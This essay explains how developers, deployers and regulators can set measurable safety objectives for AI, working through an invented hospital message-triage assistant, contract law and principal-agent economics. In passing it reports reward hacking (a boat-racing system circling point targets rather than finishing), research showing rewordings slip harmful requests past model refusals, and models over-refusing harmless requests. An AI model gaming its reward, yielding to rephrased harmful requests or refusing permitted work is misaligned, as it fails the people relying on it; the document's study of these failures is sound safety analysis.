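# Measurable safety objectives for AI systems shared by developers, deployers and regulators

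## What a measurable safety objective contains, and who has to agree on it

A safety objective for an AI system is an agreed statement of which harm counts as a failure, under what conditions, how to measure it, how much of it is acceptable, and what follows if the system exceeds that amount. Organisations need one because they divide the work. One company trains a general-purpose model, another may build a product on top of it, a hospital or a bank uses the product, and a public authority oversees some or all of them. Each wants the system to be safe, but they may well mean different things by "safe".

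"Safe" is easier to define in some industries than in AI. *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond that came out of a 2023 workshop, calls an aircraft safe if it reaches its destination, keeps its passengers unharmed and does not hurt the environment. For an AI system, the paper lists four candidate meanings: it harms nobody, it does more good than harm, it does less harm than whatever it replaces, or it only has the potential to do less harm later on. These definitions can conflict. For example, a system that injures ten people a year where its predecessor injured fifty is safe under the third definition but unsafe under the first.

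The meaning shifts with the field, too. In the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), safety stands for resistance to adversarial inputs in computer vision, for safe movement in robotics and for reliable inference in healthcare. And a formal definition may not help much. The car industry works with "absence of unreasonable risk", which, as Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, points out, means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall. (His comparison is with food: non-toxic is not the same as edible.)

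A clause that reads "the system must be safe" is of little use. A tester cannot design a test for it because no result would clearly count as failing. A vendor cannot price it because it could mean one failure in a hundred or one in ten thousand, and the costs of meeting those rates may differ enormously. A court or regulator can enforce it only by deciding, after someone has been injured, what the parties should have meant.

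A number in the clause also needs a definition of what it measures. Pieces Technologies, a Texas company whose software summarises patient records, advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure (a hallucination is a statement that the model has made up). The figure alone doesn't specify which errors are severe, or whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or patients. The Texas attorney general alleged that the metrics were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals, and the company denied wrongdoing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Under the 2024 settlement, as Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* describes it, the company must disclose what the metric means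 and how it calculated the rate, or retain an independent auditor.

### An invented hospital

The following example, used throughout, is invented. A hospital group receives 50,000 patient messages a month, of which 1,000 are urgent. It wants an AI assistant to sort them and send the urgent ones straight to a nurse. A vendor builds the assistant on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The failure everyone worries about is an urgent message not reaching a nurse within 15 minutes. When staff sort the messages alone, they miss 5 in every 1,000 urgent ones by that definition, or about 5 a month.

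| Vague version | Measurable version |
|---|---|
| The assistant must sort patient messages safely and reliably. | Among urgent messages that patients write in English to the group's existing clinics, fewer than 1 in 1,000 fails to reach a nurse within 15 minutes, over any twelve months. An independent verifier confirms this before launch on the group's own past messages, and regular checks of live messages confirm it afterwards. If the rate reaches 1 in 1,000, staff take the sorting back until the assistant passes the test again. |

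A measurable safety objective can be stated briefly, as in "fewer than 1 miss in 1,000 urgent messages". Setting the limit at 1 when staff miss 5 is a judgment about acceptable risk. The full objective has seven parts: harm event, metric, operating domain, threshold, evidence, time window and consequence. It stops working if the parties leave out any of them.

### The seven parts

The harm event is the specific occurrence that counts as a failure. It is easily confused with the system failing to do its job. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. "Position itself in the appropriate lane for a turn" is a system requirement, which describes what the car is meant to do. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if doing so would make any other road user travelling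 at legal speed brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car can meet the system requirement and still hurt someone. Likewise, the assistant can sort messages very well overall and still leave a stroke patient waiting. If the objective doesn't specify the harm event, the vendor will count wrong labels, the hospital will count late responses by nurses, and they will get different totals for the same month.

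The metric turns events into a quantity, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the denominator. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the invented case on 2,000 real text messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Three physicians read each message without seeing the AI tools' answers, and the review found a hazard in 165 of them. One screening set-up missed 12 hazards per 1,000 messages, which sounds tolerable, but this is about 145 per 1,000 *hazards*. Counting across all messages would dilute the misses even more in the invented hospital, where only 2% of messages are urgent. An assistant that overlooked one in ten urgent messages there would miss just 2 per 1,000 messages overall. Without an agreed metric, the vendor can quote one figure and the hospital the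 other, and both would be accurate.

(The same set-up raised 729 alerts per 1,000 messages. At 50,000 messages a month that is over 36,000 alerts, and the nurses would drown. This is one reason to put the nurse and the clock into the harm event: a flood of false alarms then shows up as late messages.)

The operating domain covers the users, inputs, tools, settings and model version for which the objective holds. Khlaaf calls evaluating the risk of general-purpose models without a defined domain "intractable", because they have too many possible applications, each with its own risks. Engineers usually describe a domain as ranges of conditions and the relations between them, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) says that some of these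 relations are almost impossible to define beforehand, and proposes deriving the domain from recorded data instead.

Basu and colleagues found that their real patient messages differed in language from 41 scenarios that physicians had scripted. Colloquialisms appeared in 59.1% of the real messages and 19.5% of the scripted ones, and the real patients wrote at a lower reading level. If the parties don't specify a domain, the vendor can cite a pass on scripted messages, the hospital can cite failures on real ones, and they have no agreed way to decide which result counts.

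A domain also needs a plan for inputs outside it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, looks for evidence that a system performs safely "within its declared operational domain". In its guidance on machine learning, EASA also expects applicants to provide monitoring that detects inputs outside that domain and functions that keep operation safe when they occur. In the hospital, a message in Portuguese would go directly to a person.

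The next component is the threshold, the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) uses "criterion" for much the same thing, a standard for judging whether some attribute of the system is within safe bounds. Suppose the assistant misses 3 urgent messages in 1,000, while the staff miss 5. The vendor will call this an improvement, and the hospital will object that three patients' urgent messages were missed. Both are right, so they can't decide whether to go on without a threshold.

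Fixing the threshold before anyone sees results helps a great deal. Basu and colleagues decided in advance that a tool sorting messages without a physician must catch at least 80% of hazards and clear at least 80% of harmless messages. Their best balanced combination of tools caught 68.5% of hazards and cleared 57.5% of harmless messages. None of the set-ups they tried passed, including those that used Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If they had set the threshold afterwards, someone could have called those figures promising.

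Evidence covers who measures, on what data, and who decides the doubtful cases. The closest existing model for all this is software operations, where engineers set targets for things like response time. Google's chapter *Service Level Objectives* warns that without an objective way to measure the targets in an agreement, "disagreements will arise". The problem is worse at the hospital. If the assistant's own labels decide which messages were urgent, an urgent message that it marks as routine is never counted, so an assistant that missed every urgent message would still have a perfect record. Somebody therefore has to read some of the messages the assistant marked as routine, and the test has to specify how many and how to choose them.

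The time window changes the objective a good deal. With 1,000 urgent messages a month, "fewer than 1 in 1,000" over a single month means no misses. Over a year, with 12,000 urgent messages, it permits 11. All 11 could fall on one bank holiday weekend, and the yearly figure would not show it. Google's engineers describe the same effect with a server that handles 200 requests in every even-numbered second and none in between. Its average load matches that of a server handling a steady 100, but its peak is twice as high. If the parties don't agree on a window, whoever reports the number can choose the period that suits them.

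The last component is a consequence for missing the target. Google distinguishes a service level objective, which is only a target, from a service level agreement, which attaches explicit consequences to missing it. Consequences need not be financial. In the hospital, the consequence is operational because staff take the work back, at a cost that the vendor and the hospital can both estimate before signing. An objective without a consequence may still be testable, but the parties have no consequence to price or enforce.

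### Who has to agree

The objective involves four kinds of party: the developer, which trains or builds the model or system; the deployer, which puts it to use; the regulator; and the verifier, an independent body that tests or audits. The invented case has two developers because one company made the model and another made the assistant.

| Party | Knows | Controls | Stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
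| Developer of the model | How it trained the model, and how the model does on general tests | The model, its updates and its retirement | Reputation and some liability, though the hospital is a very small customer |
| Developer of the assistant (the vendor) | Its instructions to the model, its routing software, its own test results | The assistant's design and settings | The contract, perhaps the company |
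| Deployer (the hospital group) | Its patients, their messages, its nurses' workload | Staffing, procedures, whether to switch the assistant on | Patients' health, lawsuits, its licence |
| Regulator | Incidents across many hospitals, if they report them | Permission and penalties | Public trust, whether it admits a bad system or blocks a good one |
| Verifier | Test methods, and whatever the others let it see | Its verdict | Credibility, and future fees if clients dislike the verdict |

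The patients have the most to lose, and they usually sign nothing. The regulator is there partly on their behalf.

No single row of the table contains enough information to write the objective. The model's developer could not know that 15 minutes is the right limit, and the hospital could not know that next month's model update will change how the assistant reads slang. The parties' interests also differ. A vendor would much rather measure only the time until the assistant flags a message, because a message flagged correctly in two seconds still counts as a miss if every nurse on the shift is busy.

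*Methodologies For AI Safety Evaluation*, a paper from the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), makes deployers responsible for sourcing adequately tested components and for having a clear path to report problems back, and makes developers responsible for redesigning the system in response. In the hospital case, the hospital would report to the vendor, which may have to pass the complaint on to the model's developer. The paper also calls for a baseline before deployment. Here that is the staff's 5 in 1,000, without which nobody could later tell whether the assistant had made things worse. SCAI leaves open who decides what counts as adequate testing in a given sector.

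The problem for regulators and verifiers is that they depend on developers and deployers for information. Einarsson and his co-authors doubt that legislators know enough to be relied on entirely, and participants in their workshop repeatedly returned to the idea of independent audits. Their model is Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products in the United States. It cannot stop anyone from selling an unsafe product, but manufacturers still want its mark. An AI auditor would need more cooperation than Underwriters Laboratories does. SCAI lists reliable access to proprietary systems and confidential data among the unsolved difficulties, and a verifier for the hospital would need access to both the vendor's assistant and the patients' messages.

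A regulator can also choose between outcome-based and process-based rules. An outcome-based rule fixes the result and leaves the method to the regulated party. US nuclear regulation, for example, requires a reactor design to show an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years. *Affirmative safety* (2024) cites that figure in proposing that regulators set acceptable levels of risk for advanced AI and require developers to show they stay below them. A process-based rule instead fixes the steps, documents or management system that a party must have. UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles, is closer to this kind. It deals with the quality of a company's safety argument and prescribes no test for the vehicle, according to Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. For the hospital, an outcome-based rule would be the 1 in 1,000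 limit itself, and a process-based rule might require a risk file, training for nurses and a quarterly review of incidents. An inspector can check the file in an afternoon, and such a rule still applies where the harm is too rare to count. But the vendor and the hospital could comply fully and still miss 5 urgent messages in 1,000.

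## Why a target for a model's behaviour differs from a target for human effort

Contract lawyers had to choose between prescribing steps and prescribing results long before anyone regulated AI. The choice is difficult because people seldom control how their work turns out. A surgeon can operate faultlessly and still lose the patient, and hail can destroy a crop even when a farm worker has done everything right. A contract can specify who bears the loss in such cases.

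### Care or result

Under French law a doctor normally owes an *obligation de moyens* (a duty of means), so he must treat the patient carefully but doesn't have to cure them. A patient seeking compensation must prove that the doctor fell short of that care. A haulier owes an *obligation de résultat* (a duty of result), so he must deliver the goods. If they don't arrive, the customer need only prove that they didn't arrive, and the haulier is liable unless he shows that an event he couldn't control, foresee or resist prevented delivery.

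English lawyers draw a similar distinction between "reasonable skill and care" and "fitness for purpose". A contract can require both, and the two can conflict, as they did at Robin Rigg, a pair of offshore wind farms in the Solway Firth. The contractor MT Højgaard designed and installed the foundations for the energy company E.ON. The contract required compliance with J101, an international design standard, and a design that would "ensure a lifetime of twenty years". One value in J101's formulas was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the standard greatly overstated the foundations' strength. The foundations began to fail shortly after completion, and the repairs cost €26.25 million, according to the summary in Atkin Chambers' *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East* (2017).

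The trial court found that MT Højgaard had not been negligent, according to Keating Chambers' *Fitness for purpose*, but held it liable because it had promised a result. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It held that the contractor owed only reasonable skill and care and, according to HFW's *A Supreme judgment that's fit for purpose* (2017), had met that duty. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with E.ON. It held that the technical requirements were only a minimum and that the contractor had to identify where the design needed more. Generally, a contractor who agrees both to follow a design and to achieve a result takes the risk that the design cannot achieve it.

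The court didn't decide whether MT Højgaard had promised foundations that would actually last twenty years or only a design that one could objectively expect to last that long, because the foundations failed on either reading. In an AI contract, that difference could easily decide whether the vendor is in breach. Suppose the hospital's assistant has a true miss rate of 0.8 per 1,000 urgent messages, a fifth below the limit. Over 12,000 messages a year, that makes 9.6 misses on average. The objective requires fewer than 1 in 1,000, so 12 misses in a year are too many. If the misses are independent, chance alone will push the count to 12 or more in about one year in four. In those years, the vendor is in breach if it promised that the actual count would stay under the limit, but not if it promised an assistant that one could expect to stay under it.

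### Paying for work that nobody can watch

Economists approach the same problem through pay. In Holmström's *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), an employer cannot see how hard an agent works, only a result that depends partly on effort and partly on luck. Flat pay gives the agent no reason to work hard. Tying pay to the result gives the agent a reason, but it also makes the agent's income depend on luck, and a cautious person wants compensation for that risk. The best contract balances the incentive to work against the risk to the agent.

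Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), contains a simple version in which the agent chooses between high and low effort. The best pay s(x) for a result x then satisfies

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · [1 − L(x)/H(x)]

Here u′ is how much the agent values a little more money at that level of pay, so the left side rises as pay rises. H(x) and L(x) are the likelihoods of the result under high and low effort. The constant λ makes the job worth taking, and μ makes high effort worth choosing. The employer in effect pays according to what the result indicates about effort. If a result is equally likely under high and low effort, the bracket is zero and the agent gets the flat amount. If it is twice as likely under low effort, the bracket is −1 and he gets less than that.

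In Holmström's example, a repairman's effort determines how long, on average, a machine runs before it breaks down. In his numerical solution, the repairman earns 1/16 if the machine fails at once, 1/4 if it runs for exactly the average time, and more if it runs longer. Even with this contract, he puts in only half the effort he would if the owner could watch him.

Now suppose the owner can find out which component failed, and some components are beyond the repairman's control. The owner should use that information, and pay more for the same running time when the fault lay in one of those. This is the informativeness principle: an additional signal improves the contract if, and only if, it carries information about what the agent did beyond what the result already reveals. In symbols, a signal y is useless exactly when the joint likelihood of x and y under effort a splits into g(x, y) · h(x,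 a), so that effort appears only in the part that doesn't contain y. A noisy signal still helps, provided it costs nothing to collect. (Holmström's proof relies on a mathematical shortcut that is not always valid, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) extends the result to cases where it may fail.)

The principle also identifies signals to ignore. Suppose a householder can make a burglary less likely but cannot affect how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest in full, because the size of the loss is no evidence of whether the householder locked the door.

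The hospital would therefore look at the rota when judging how many messages the nurses sorting them had missed. Four misses on a night when two colleagues were off sick are weaker evidence of carelessness than four on a quiet night.

### What changes when a model does the work

All of this assumes that effort is a burden to the agent. In a footnote, Holmström considers an agent for whom effort is no burden up to some limit and impossible beyond it. That agent works at the limit without an incentive scheme. An AI model is close to that case. Processing a message thoroughly is no burden to it, so the hospital doesn't need to motivate it. The model still misses urgent messages, and a bonus would not reduce the number it misses.

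A penalty clause can motivate only the firms around the model. The vendor's effort *is* hidden and costly in Holmström's sense. The hospital can't easily see how many real messages the vendor tested or whether anyone read through the errors. The informativeness principle therefore applies to the vendor much as it does to the repairman, and the hospital has good reason to ask for the test logs as well as the number of misses.

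Developers do train models with rewards, and *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the developer as an employer, the language model as its agent and the reward function as part of a contract between them. That is a reasonable way to think about training, but a training reward is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the model's parameters. By withholding a payment in March, the hospital can give the vendor a reason to change that number, but it cannot change the number itself.

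"Reasonable care" has no settled meaning for a model either. A court can compare a nurse with a competent nurse in the same position, but it could compare the assistant with a competent nurse, rival assistants or last year's version, and the assistant might pass one comparison and fail another. Nobody can look for signs of inattention in how the assistant worked, since the software ran in the same way whether or not it sorted the message correctly. A court can still ask whether the *vendor* took reasonable care in building and testing it. The parties can judge the assistant's own behaviour only by its results, and since nobody can honestly promise that it will never miss a message, they have to agree on how often it may miss one.

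A rate describes a distribution of outcomes, and economists already think of human work this way. Holmström credits James Mirrlees with the idea of treating the agent as choosing a distribution over results. This is almost literally true of a language model, because it computes probabilities for possible continuations of a text. But while the repairman's distribution shifts in a known direction with his effort alone, a model's shifts with the wording of the request, the tools available, the settings and the version. Nobody has a reliable theory of how these factors change it.

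*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) compares testing language models to crash-testing cars. Engineers expect a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h to withstand one at any lower speed, because they know which physical quantities matter. That kind of knowledge is missing for language models, so a pass on one phrasing doesn't guarantee a pass on one that looks easier.

### The same request in other words

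Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, claim that "leading" language models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them at rates of 5–20% when the phrasing changes slightly. They cite *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl also co-wrote. The original experiment supports a narrower claim. Stanovsky and colleagues wrapped each of 160 harmful requests in 20 instructions that differed slightly, for example in capital letters and punctuation. They tested 11 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and used GPT-4o-mini to judge the 35,200 answers. Each model received a safety score for each of the 20 versions. For most models the best and worst scores were at least 5% apart, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, they were 20% apart.

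The 5–20% is the gap between a model's best and worst overall scores. The share of requests on which a model changes its answer could be larger, because a request that becomes unsafe and another that becomes safe cancel out in the total. The models were also mostly small ones that anyone can download, so calling them "leading" is an exaggeration. Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the best and worst of 20 scores will usually differ a bit. But chance doesn't explain all of it, because a median of 24% of the pairs of wordings compared differed significantly.

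A later experiment deals with chance directly. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, put 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms: the standard wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of Chinese and English, and an indirect question. Between 5% and 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. The team then put the standard wording to two of the models five times over, with the setting that controls randomness at zero. The text of the answers often changed, but not one request went from safe to unsafe. That makes random variation an unlikely explanation for the switches. (These are not the newest models, and three of the four rewordings came out of the same Chinese translation software, so the exact percentages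 may not carry over to other models or other kinds of rewording.)

No single rewording was consistently dangerous across models. Translation into Chinese raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of unsafe answers from 7.6% to 13.5% but barely changed the rate for GPT-4o, a larger model from the same developer. The indirect question cut DeepSeek-V3's rate from 18.9% to 6.8%. A hospital that has learnt which phrasings lead one version of a model to give unsafe answers therefore can't assume that the same phrasings will cause problems in the next version.

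Gemini 2.5 Pro's unsafe rate on the 370 requests depends on how it is counted. It was 14.9% in the standard wording, about 10% averaged over the five forms, and 27.8% when counting every request that got an unsafe answer in at least one form. For a model that might help someone build a weapon, the last figure is the most relevant, since a person who meets a refusal can rephrase. In the hospital, nobody is trying to get their own message misrouted, so the relevant figure is an average over messages as patients really write them. Sensitivity to wording is therefore less of a concern there, but only if the test messages have the same mix of wordings as the live ones.

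Like the wording, the software around the model can affect its answers. Suppose a patient writes "still no better" a day after reporting chest pain. If the vendor's software passes on only the newest message, the model will probably mark it as routine. If the software also passes on yesterday's message, the same model has enough information to mark the new one as urgent. Testing the model on the same patients with both kinds of software could give quite different miss rates on the same day.

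Both rates would depend on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. A regulator comparing several developers' models might prefer to test them all with the same plainer software, while the hospital needs the rate for the software it will use. The model developer's published results therefore can't replace a test of the finished assistant.

### Incomplete contracts and a vase

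The parties can't write down every situation in advance, however carefully they test. Lawyers and economists call this the problem of incomplete contracts, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that AI developers have the same problem with reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour in training. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Similarly, OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game, and the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

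Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield go through the reasons contracts have gaps and find a parallel in AI for most of them. The examples on the right are from the invented hospital.

| Why contracts have gaps | Why rewards have gaps | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thinks of every circumstance | Designers overlook side effects | A daughter writes on behalf of her father, who has collapsed |
| Drafting costs time and money | So does engineering | Nobody collects examples of a very rare emergency |
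| A court can't verify the fact at a reasonable cost | No known training method can teach the behaviour | "Escalate if the patient sounds frightened" |
| The parties plan to renegotiate later | Designers plan to revise the reward | The vendor adjusts the assistant after three months of live messages |

"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" concludes that a misspecified reward is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that better drafting alone won't prevent it. People manage with incomplete contracts because other things fill the gaps. In the paper's example, someone pays a worker to carry boxes across a room, and the contract doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it anyway, because breaking it might cost her money, her job or her reputation, and because she would feel ashamed. If it's unclear what she owes, a court can decide. A robot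 rewarded only for moving the boxes knocks the vase over.

Adding a rule about vases would not help either. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the worker should perhaps break the vase, unless it is sacred to the people she is trying to help. In the paper's account, she has common sense about which actions her community would condemn. The two authors conjecture that any robust solution will have to let an AI system consult norms from outside its reward in the same way.

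They acknowledge a weak point in the analogy. A human agent already has interests of her own, but a designer sets an AI system's goal, so in principle there is nothing to bargain over. They answer that the system pursues the reward as written, so its goal conflicts with the designer's wherever that reward differs from what the designer meant, as it did in the boat race.

In 2018 the natural example was a robot with a hand-written reward. Developers now train language models on enormous amounts of human text, which includes many accounts of people getting into trouble for breaking things like vases. Some also train on written principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the developer Anthropic, a model criticises and revises its own answers against a list of principles. Stanczak and colleagues, who include Hadfield, list it among the ways to build such principles into a model's reasoning.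 A current model told to move boxes would probably take the vase into account, which is a real part of what was missing in the 2018 example.

A learned principle is probably not enough to rely on. The five models that Zhou and colleagues tested had evidently learned a norm against helping with harmful requests, since they refused 71–91% of them in the standard wording, yet rewording was enough to get past it for some requests. Rewording also made models refuse 6–18% of harmless requests that they had previously answered. And principles need interpreting. Stanczak and colleagues point out that the meanings of "harmful" and "bias" in "no harmful bias" depend on the context. An assistant that followed the principle "When in doubt, alert a nurse" could produce the kind of excessive false alarms that Basu and colleagues measured. Colleagues would soon correct a new nurse who did that, but the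 assistant would continue until somebody read the logs and changed its instructions.

One argument that principles are nevertheless better than limits is that anything that maximises a quantity under explicit constraints tends to end up at the edge of one of them, as companies often do with the law. LaCroix and Bengio (2020) observe this in *Learning from Learning Machines*, but they can prove it only for a simple class of problems and admit that it doesn't hold in general. Still, a vendor with a limit of 1 in 1,000 has little reason to spend money on getting from 0.9 in 1,000 to 0.5. That is acceptable if the hospital chose the limit well. The more serious risk is that the vendor cuts spending on something the limit doesn't cover, such as the tone of the automatic replies. The hospital can add a principle for those cases, but it can't test or price the principle as it can the limit.

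### People vary too

One objection is that human behaviour also varies. A nurse reads a message differently at four in the morning than at noon, and two nurses may disagree about the same message. Neither Stanovsky's team nor Zhou's tested its rewordings on people, so their results can't show that a nurse would be more consistent. Variation alone doesn't make a target impossible, since targets are set for nurses despite it.

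The objection is right about the amount of variation, but the pattern seems to differ. In Zhou's repeated runs, the same wording got the same verdict every time, while an equivalent wording could get the opposite one. People plausibly treat equivalent wordings alike but vary from one occasion to the next. A nurse who understands "crushing chest pain" also understands "like an elephant sitting on me", and her bad nights have causes that a manager can recognise, such as a double shift.

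Forty nurses make somewhat different mistakes, and one may catch what another would have missed. The hospital's clinics all use the same assistant, so they all share its faults. If it always misreads a particular turn of phrase that occurs in 1 urgent message in 200, it will miss 5 messages a month, as many as the staff miss in total, all from patients who happen to talk that way. An update could then remove the fault overnight and introduce a different one, whereas a hospital doesn't replace all its nurses at once.

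The same repeatability makes the assistant much easier to test than a nurse. Before launch, the hospital can run last year's 12,000 urgent messages through it, then reword every message and run them all again.

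## Turning a harm into something that can be counted

To run that test, the hospital has to decide which of last year's messages were urgent and what counts as missing one. Its underlying fear is that someone having a stroke will be treated too late, and it has to turn that fear into something a person with a spreadsheet can count.

### From the feared harm to a number

The first step is to name the harm and who suffers it. Einarsson and colleagues distinguish harm to individuals, to groups and to society. In their examples, a robot that punctured a can of bear spray and put several people in hospital harmed individuals, while a hiring system that learned to discriminate against women harmed a group. They suggest rating each harm by its severity and the scale at which the system operates, since a small harm to each user of a social network can add up to a very large one.

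An overall rate can hide harm to a group. Suppose 600 of the hospital's 12,000 urgent messages a year come from patients who learned English late in life. The assistant misses 6 of those and 4 of the other 11,400. That makes 10 misses, or 0.83 per 1,000, which is within the limit. But among the 600 the rate is 10 per 1,000, twice the staff's rate. The hospital could set a separate limit for this group, although a limit of 1 in 1,000 on 600 messages would allow no misses.

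Next, the hospital traces the path from the message to the harm. A patient writes that one side of her face has gone numb. The vendor's software passes the message to the model, the model labels it, a nurse opens it and phones her, and an ambulance takes her to be treated. Any of these steps can go wrong, so the hospital could count several different events.

| Point on the path | What the hospital could count | Drawback |
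|---|---|---|
| The model labels the message | Urgent messages labelled as routine | Leaves out messages that the software loses or that no nurse has time to open |
| A nurse opens the message | Urgent messages that no nurse opens within 15 minutes | Somebody still has to decide which messages were urgent |
| The nurse responds | Patients who get no call within an hour | Also depends on the nurse's judgment |
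| The patient gets treatment | Patients who arrive too late for it | Also depends on traffic and on how long the patient waited before writing |
| The patient recovers or doesn't | Deaths and lasting disabilities | Very few cases, and some would have happened anyway |

Deaths and disabilities are what the hospital actually cares about, but it can't run a contract on them. If one missed message in 50 led to lasting harm, an assistant exactly at the limit would miss 12 messages a year and cause such a case about once every four years. Counting messages that no nurse opens in time is a compromise between counting deaths and counting wrong labels. Such delays happen often enough to measure, and the count covers the steps that the vendor and the hospital control between them. (A nurse who opens the message promptly and misjudges it doesn't show up in this count. The hospital needs a separate check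 for that.)

The hospital uses urgent messages as the denominator because its server already logs them, but it could count patients instead. Suppose a man with chest pain writes three times in an hour and a nurse opens only the last message. That is two misses in three messages, but perhaps no misses if the hospital counts patients. Counting messages gives patients who send more messages a greater influence on the rate.

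Once the operating domain is fixed, each message still has to be classified as inside or outside it. The objective covers messages in English, but some patients mix English with Spanish. If the assistant's own language check does the classifying, the messages the assistant is most likely to misread may be left out of the count. A person should classify at least the doubtful ones.

The scoring rule then states how to treat each case, including awkward ones such as a message whose opening time is missing from the log. Two people applying the rule separately should reach the same verdict, and the hospital can test whether they do. Suppose two nurses each read the same 1,000 messages and each mark 20 as urgent, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, which sounds excellent. But most of that agreement is on messages that are obviously routine. Cohen's kappa, a standard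 measure, corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.98, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each nurse marked 2% of messages as urgent at random. That chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.961. Kappa is therefore 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A limit of 1 miss in 1,000 urgent messages means very little when half the list of urgent messages depends on who compiled it. The nurses would need to discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the rule and try again on new messages.

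### Harm, behaviour and ability

The quantities that people use to describe the safety of an AI system fall into three kinds.

| Quantity | At the hospital | How early it is available | How closely it tracks harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that occurred | Patients who were worse off because a nurse saw their message late | Only after launch, and often months later | It is the harm itself, but cases are few and people dispute the cause |
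| Unsafe behaviour in tests | Urgent past messages that the assistant would have sent on too late | Before launch, once the assistant is finished | Closely if the test resembles live use, otherwise loosely |
| Capability | The model's score on questions from medical exams | As soon as the model exists | Loosely, because it shows what the model can do and not what the finished assistant will do |

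The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes a similar division in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy separates tests of a model's maximum capability, usually before the developer adds safeguards, from tests with the safeguards in place. Developers use the first kind to work out which safeguards they need and the second to help decide whether to release the model. The results therefore don't conflict if a model does badly on one kind and well on the other.

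Greater capability can also raise or lower risk, depending on the harm. A model that knows a lot of biology is more worrying if the feared harm is a biological weapon, which is partly why companies set capability thresholds. At the hospital, the danger is a model that knows too little medicine. The Forum notes in passing that limits on capability can pose safety risks too.

A controlled trial measures something closer to real harm than either kind of test does. In the Forum's example, one group of people gets an AI model, another gets only web search, and both attempt the same steps of a laboratory protocol. The difference in their results indicates how much risk the model adds. The hospital could use the same design by letting the assistant sort messages at half its clinics, chosen at random, while staff at the other half sort them as before. This would measure the assistant's effects, but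 patients would have to be exposed to it.

A test on past messages is safer, but it shows only when the assistant would have flagged a message, not whether a nurse would have been free to open it. To estimate that, the hospital could run the assistant for a few weeks while staff still sort every message, then combine the times of its flags with records of how quickly nurses respond.

### Whether a test measures the right thing

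A test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. The term comes from psychology, where a "construct" is something nobody can measure directly, such as intelligence or anxiety. Safety is also a construct, but the number of messages opened late can be counted directly.

In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks handle this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched for those about benchmarks, and used GPT-4o mini to discard irrelevant ones. Then 29 experts went through the remaining 522 and kept 445 for the review.

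About 78% of the 445 papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 17.1% included any randomly chosen test items. Only 16.0% of the papers gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results, and only 53.4% offered evidence that their benchmark was valid.

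As a check, two experts each reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a statistic related to Cohen's kappa. They had a written codebook but still disagreed a good deal about what a paper had done, so the percentages are probably not accurate to the decimal places given. The review also covers only conference papers up to 2024, so its findings may not apply to the tests that companies and industry bodies publish themselves.

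One of the review's examples shows how a test can mislead even when all its questions are sound. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model that does well on them may still fail on the same problems with larger numbers. A hospital that tested its assistant on messages from a nurses' training manual would have the same problem, because manuals use clear cases.

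Comparing several tests can reveal such faults. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two conditions. Tests of the same construct should give results that rise and fall together, which is convergent validity, and tests of different constructs should be distinguishable, which is discriminant validity. The simplest mathematical version treats a score as

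x = λF + e

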